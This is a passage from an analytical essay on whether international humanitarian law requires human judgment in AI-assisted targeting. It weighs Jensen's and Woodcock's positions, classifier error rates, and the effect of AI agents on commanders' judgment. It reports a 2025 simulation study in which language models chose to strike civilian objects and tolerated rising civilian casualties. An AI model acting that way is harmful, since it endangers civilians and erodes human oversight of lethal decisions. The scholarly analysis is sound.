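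Developers also need time to build legal compliance into a system. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* reports that speed and scale now take priority over legal compliance, and that developers have often sidelined testing and evaluation. Compliance by design will achieve little if an army deploys a system before anyone has tested it.

### Limits set in advance

Even a well-designed system raises the question of whether someone must supervise it during the attack. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology defends some uses of "off-the-loop" systems, meaning autonomous weapons that operate without this supervision. Wood argues that people can keep both control and clear lines of responsibility if they set operational constraints and targeting parameters beforehand.

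Much of this fits the accounts above. For automatic air defence, Boutin already treats the decision to activate the system and the limits placed on it as the important human conduct. One of the originators of the concept of meaningful human control, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, says that it always referred to processes and rules, not to physical control over a weapon. Kwik found that some sources regard live supervision as essential, while others reject it as a strict legal requirement. Kwik includes it in the framework but warns that it may not belong there.

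The best reply to Wood is that advance limits work only while the situation stays within what the commander foresaw. A commander can confine a system to an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes and be reasonably sure of what it will encounter. The warehouse, however, has apartment blocks on two sides. A family may come home early, or the enemy may move the rockets out, and either could make the strike disproportionate. With nobody watching, the attacker may never learn that the duty to call off the attack has arisen. Wood could answer that the commander should then set narrower limits or choose another weapon, and in many cases that would be enough. But near the warehouse, limits narrow enough to be safe might rule out using the off-the-loop system.

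## The opposing view and the points on which the sides part

Wood still expects a commander to exercise judgment, but at an earlier stage. Other lawyers deny that IHL requires human judgment in targeting at all. They write mainly about autonomous weapons, but much of their argument also applies to decision-support systems. If a weapon may lawfully select and attack a target by itself, a commander could presumably also adopt a program's assessment that a strike on the rocket warehouse would be proportionate.

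### The case against a human requirement

In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, examined what states had said in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and found no consensus on the legal role of human decisions. Jensen therefore concluded that the law does not currently require a human to decide which targets to select and engage. States could still agree on such a requirement.

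In a companion article, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Jensen goes through Article 57 of the Protocol clause by clause. Jensen argues that its rules "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed", and that a machine may one day complete it as well as a person or better. On this view, no state may field an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish targets, apply proportionality and call off an attack when circumstances change. But if a machine can do these things, Jensen wants the law to require the "best application possible" and not the "best application humanly possible". Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, took a similar position in 2019, accepting that human control can help armed forces apply the law but denying that it is "an end in itself".

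Jensen also quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who challenges two of the grounds for Woodcock's argument. Kurosaki regards the law's focus on human decision-makers as a product of history, and thinks the standard of the reasonable military commander could be adapted to computers. Woodcock uses the Martens Clause to bring the value of life into the proportionality test, but Kurosaki reads it as a reason to use autonomous weapons if they would spare more civilians.

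Critics often object that nobody would be accountable for a machine's decision. Jensen replies that "those who plan or decide" includes everyone up the chain of command, and borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot bombs a target in bad weather after a targeting cell, which includes a lawyer, has approved it. The pilot never sees the target, gathers no intelligence about it and performs no legal analysis. Attacks like this are routine. The example is a strong objection to the view that the person releasing the weapon must make the legal judgment. It is a weaker objection to Woodcock, who looks for human agency along the whole chain, because analysts and a lawyer did the reasoning before the pilot took off.

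Woodcock's article also cites McFarland and Galliott (2021), who see autonomous systems as a means of exercising human judgment and control. If a commander sets a program to count everyone in the apartment blocks as a civilian unless there is strong evidence otherwise, the program carries out the commander's judgment.

People might make part of the proportionality judgment in advance. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher raised the possibility of conservative or adjustable levels of collateral damage, and Marco Sassóli suggested in 2014 that better technology might allow people to program criteria for proportionality. For example, a commander could allow no more than two expected civilian deaths at the warehouse. A low ceiling leaves a margin for error, but two deaths could still be excessive if the rockets lack fuses and destroying them brings almost no advantage. The commander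 would also have to specify how much advantage the strike must bring, which depends on the circumstances that night.

The moral case for machines rests largely on how badly people perform. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), report that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In one case, American soldiers saw a group cutting grass in an area where enemy forces had attacked before. The soldiers mistook sickles for guns, and took the group for men because the women and girls had removed their headscarves to carry the grass. They killed one person and injured four, all aged between 6 and 17. Trabucco and Heller argue that if machines would make fewer such mistakes, banning them would be a decision "to prefer more death to less death". They add that states that own such machines would then be obliged to use them, because attackers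 have a duty to choose the means that best spares civilians.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) also challenges the claim that machines cannot comply with IHL because they lack human understanding and compassion. Heller points out that anyone who counts soldiers' compassion in their favour must also count the times when soldiers deliberately kill civilians.

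### A way of deciding or a result

No rule of international law expressly addresses AI in war, as the Harvard legal paper *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025) notes, so both sides have to argue from older wording. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "refrain from deciding to launch" a disproportionate one. The drafters of 1977 surely pictured human beings doing this, though presumably with the tools of their time. The wording is clear about who bears the duty, but less clear about how much of the work those people may hand over.

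Jensen and Woodcock both think that the law prescribes a process, so an officer who bombs the warehouse without any analysis breaches Article 57 even if, by luck, nobody is hurt. They disagree about whether people must do the analysis. An officer with a recommendation system is plainly someone who decides upon an attack. Jensen would require that officer to have good grounds for believing that the program had done the analysis properly, while Woodcock would require the officer and the staff to do it themselves.

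Jensen's argument from the lack of consensus is strongest against anyone who claims that states have created a new rule. The International Court of Justice's 1996 nuclear weapons opinion also favours Jensen, because the court found that a weapon's legality does not depend on specific authorisation. But Woodcock derives the need for human reasoning from an existing rule, the ban on "excessive" harm. Disagreement among states about what a treaty requires does not mean that it requires nothing, and a court would still have to interpret "excessive".

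Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, offer a different legal basis for human judgment. They treat modern war as a form of government, in which a powerful state decides about individual civilians on the other side. Officials who hold such power in peacetime must consider each case and may not bind their discretion in advance. In a talk to the Geneva meeting of experts, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, Lieblich (2016) found a similar duty in Article 57, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. An autonomous weapon binds the commander's discretion because its program fixes the response beforehand. Lieblich also posed a dilemma for anyone who relies on the commander's earlier judgment. A weapon whose actions the commander can foresee exactly is probably too simple to satisfy IHL, but if the commander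 can't foresee them, the earlier judgment did not really cover the attack.

Jensen reads "constant care" more modestly, as a duty to design and use systems with civilian safety in mind, so that, for example, a driverless supply truck avoids running people over. Lieblich concedes that IHL does not refer directly to administrative law, and the comparison with government fits a strong state fighting an armed group better than two large armies fighting each other. It also fits decision-support systems only in part, because a commander who can reject the program's advice still has discretion. The argument would apply if the commander had no time to reject the advice, or if headquarters had ordered officers to follow it.

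Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, defend human choice while conceding a good deal to Jensen. They assume that machines may follow IHL better than people do, perhaps even on proportionality, and find it difficult to argue that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons. But they object that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets without ever requiring them, and that a machine that attacks every lawful target would remove this freedom to hold back. They recall George Orwell, who during the Spanish Civil War declined to shoot an enemy soldier running along a trench while holding up his trousers, although shooting him would have been lawful.

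Shany and Shereshevsky find some legal support for human control in the principle of humanity and more in human rights law. But they see an important difference for human dignity between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. A commander whose system recommends attacking the warehouse can still decline. They therefore defend a person's final choice, whereas Woodcock wants people to do the weighing that comes before it.

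States may still settle part of this by agreement. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, quotes a draft from the Geneva talks under which "context-appropriate human judgment and control is needed" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with IHL, including proportionality. The draft goes further than Jensen would. But Davidovic also sees growing agreement that people may exercise this judgment before deployment, which might allow a ceiling set in advance. According to The Science Diplomat, governments agreed in November 2026 to develop rules, and experts have two years to draft them.

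Those rules would cover autonomous weapons but not the program that advises on the warehouse. Still, if states declared that applying proportionality requires human judgment, they could only awkwardly limit that statement to autonomous weapons, because the same rule governs every attack. Clear national positions on decision-support systems, for example in military manuals, would be more direct evidence, as would a court judgment on a commander who had simply adopted a program's output.

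### Comparing people with machines

Trabucco and Heller want researchers to break each legal principle down into mental tasks, measure how well soldiers and machines perform them now, and estimate how far each could improve. To spare a parked civilian truck, for instance, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies rather than ammunition. Researchers could then map the situations in which soldiers or machines do better. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody has made this comparison systematically and call their own analysis "impressionistic". They give good evidence that humans make mistakes, but much less evidence that a machine would have recognised the sickles.

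In a 2023 article, Woodcock rejects the question of whether AI can "comply better" than people, arguing that it wrongly equates an algorithm's output with human judgment and treats IHL as if only effects mattered. Marta Bo (2025), of the Asser Institute, also sets out to rebut the "humans vs. AWS" (autonomous weapon systems) narrative. In a 2025 chapter, Klonowska and Woodcock extend the criticism to speed and accuracy, the usual measures of performance.

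Speed is an advantage only if people use the time it saves well. A program that finds a target in ten seconds instead of an hour could give a legal adviser most of an hour to examine that target, or it could give the adviser 360 targets an hour.

A classifier can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a constructed example, 20 of the 1,000 people in a district are lawful targets. A classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time about each group flags 18 of the 20 targets and 98 of the 980 other people. An army could truthfully call this system 90 per cent accurate, although only 18 of the 116 people it flags, or about 16 per cent, are lawful targets. A program that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate. For even half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to be right about roughly 98 per cent of the people who are not targets.

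Defenders of the comparison can reply that human decisions need the same scrutiny. A soldier who is right 90 per cent of the time about each group would produce the same list, and armies rarely publish a soldier's error rate. This is a good reply, because the result follows from the small number of real targets, whether a person or a machine assesses them. Machines mainly change the scale, since a program can assess all 1,000 people in the time a soldier takes to assess one.

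Commanders will mostly use people and software together. Suppose an officer reviews all 116 flags, is also right 90 per cent of the time about each group, and makes mistakes independently of the program. About 26 people would remain on the list, 16 of them lawful targets and 10 not. If the officer simply approves what the program flags, all 98 people flagged by mistake stay on the list. Testing the program and the officer separately would not show which of these will happen. A useful trial would therefore compare staff alone, the program alone and staff using the program, on past cases where investigators later established the facts. It would report wrongly flagged civilians separately from missed targets.

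Such a trial could settle much about distinction, the only principle Trabucco and Heller examine. Proportionality is much harder to score. Investigators can often find out whether a man was a fighter, but they have no correct answer against which to check a judgment that nine deaths were excessive. Researchers could measure how often a program agrees with a panel of experienced commanders, but that would not show whether the panel was right. For now, the comparison is better suited to information systems than to recommendation systems.

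### What better models change

Some of Woodcock's premises concern the proportionality standard. Others concern machine learning, and these can go out of date. Woodcock took several of them from a 2018 critique of deep learning by the AI researcher Gary Marcus, including the claims that models need enormous amounts of data, cannot extrapolate beyond the correlations in their training data and presume "a largely stable world".

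As general claims about AI, these are now out of date. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can now process orders, intelligence reports and intercepted messages together. Davidovic describes agents built on such models that follow a goal stated in ordinary language, reconcile conflicting reports and send another sensor when the evidence is poor. AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, so they can do more than repeat known answers. In the earlier example of two bridges, a model with the whole intelligence file could show that the enemy's three pontoon bridges make the second strike far less valuable, even though nobody had created a data field for alternative crossings.

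Other technical premises are sounder. A model cannot account for a pontoon bridge that nobody reported, and enemies will still try to deceive it. A language model can explain its advice in fluent prose, but the explanation need not reflect what produced the advice. Davidovic thinks these models add a new kind of opacity. A computer can check an AI's mathematical proof, but no such check exists for a judgment that civilian harm would be "excessive". Researchers could at least test a model on pairs of cases that differ in one fact, to see whether its advice changes when the fact matters legally and stays the same when it doesn't.

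Some evidence exists on how language models choose targets, but it is already old. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises across three regions, in which models made the decisions over many turns. The study measured how often they attacked civilian and dual-use objects and how many simulated civilian deaths they tolerated. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average casualty value of the models' choices rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

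GPT-4o (the third model) and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Drinkall used ordinary commercial and open models, not military versions, and did not claim to measure them against correct answers. The large gap between the models is probably the more lasting finding, because an army's choice of supplier may also determine how much civilian harm its software allows. Repeating the simulations with current models would be fairly easy. But even a perfect score would show only that a model avoids civilian targets in a simulation, not that it can judge proportionality.

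Woodcock's premises about the standard do not depend on test scores. Better models will not provide a common unit for civilian lives and destroyed rockets, but commanders have no such unit either, and they still decide. Woodcock also describes legal reasoning as a shared practice of making and judging claims. A bare score of 87 per cent is hardly a legal argument, but a modern model can write a reasoned opinion on the warehouse, including the best points against a strike, and a legal adviser can accept or reject it like a colleague's. The article did not have to face this difficulty. Woodcock could answer that taking part in the practice also means being answerable for one's claims and understanding what it is to lose a life. That answer would hold however much the technology improved. But it more clearly supports requiring people to make the decision and answer for it than forbidding them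 to take a program's advice.

Davidovic argues that the problem gets worse as AI agents improve. Agents are useful because they take initiative, interpret information, set their own sub-goals and remember earlier events, and each of these abilities moves part of the judgment from people to the system. If a commander asks an agent to find out who is in the apartment blocks, the agent decides which drone to send, which report to discount and when it has enough evidence to answer "four to nine civilians". Although it is nominally an information system and has recommended nothing, it has settled much of what the commander will weigh. Davidovic's minimum test is that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation and justification for what happened, and agents that combine battlefield data in this way would fail it. Human supervisors could not follow so many steps in real time and would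 probably need another AI system to help them.

The argument is mainly philosophical, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon promises to develop them for uses from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). One could also object that commanders have always depended on analysts to decide what to look for and what to leave out. But human analysts take part in the reasoning and can be questioned about it afterwards. If agents replace them, the commander may be the only person left who could notice a mistake.
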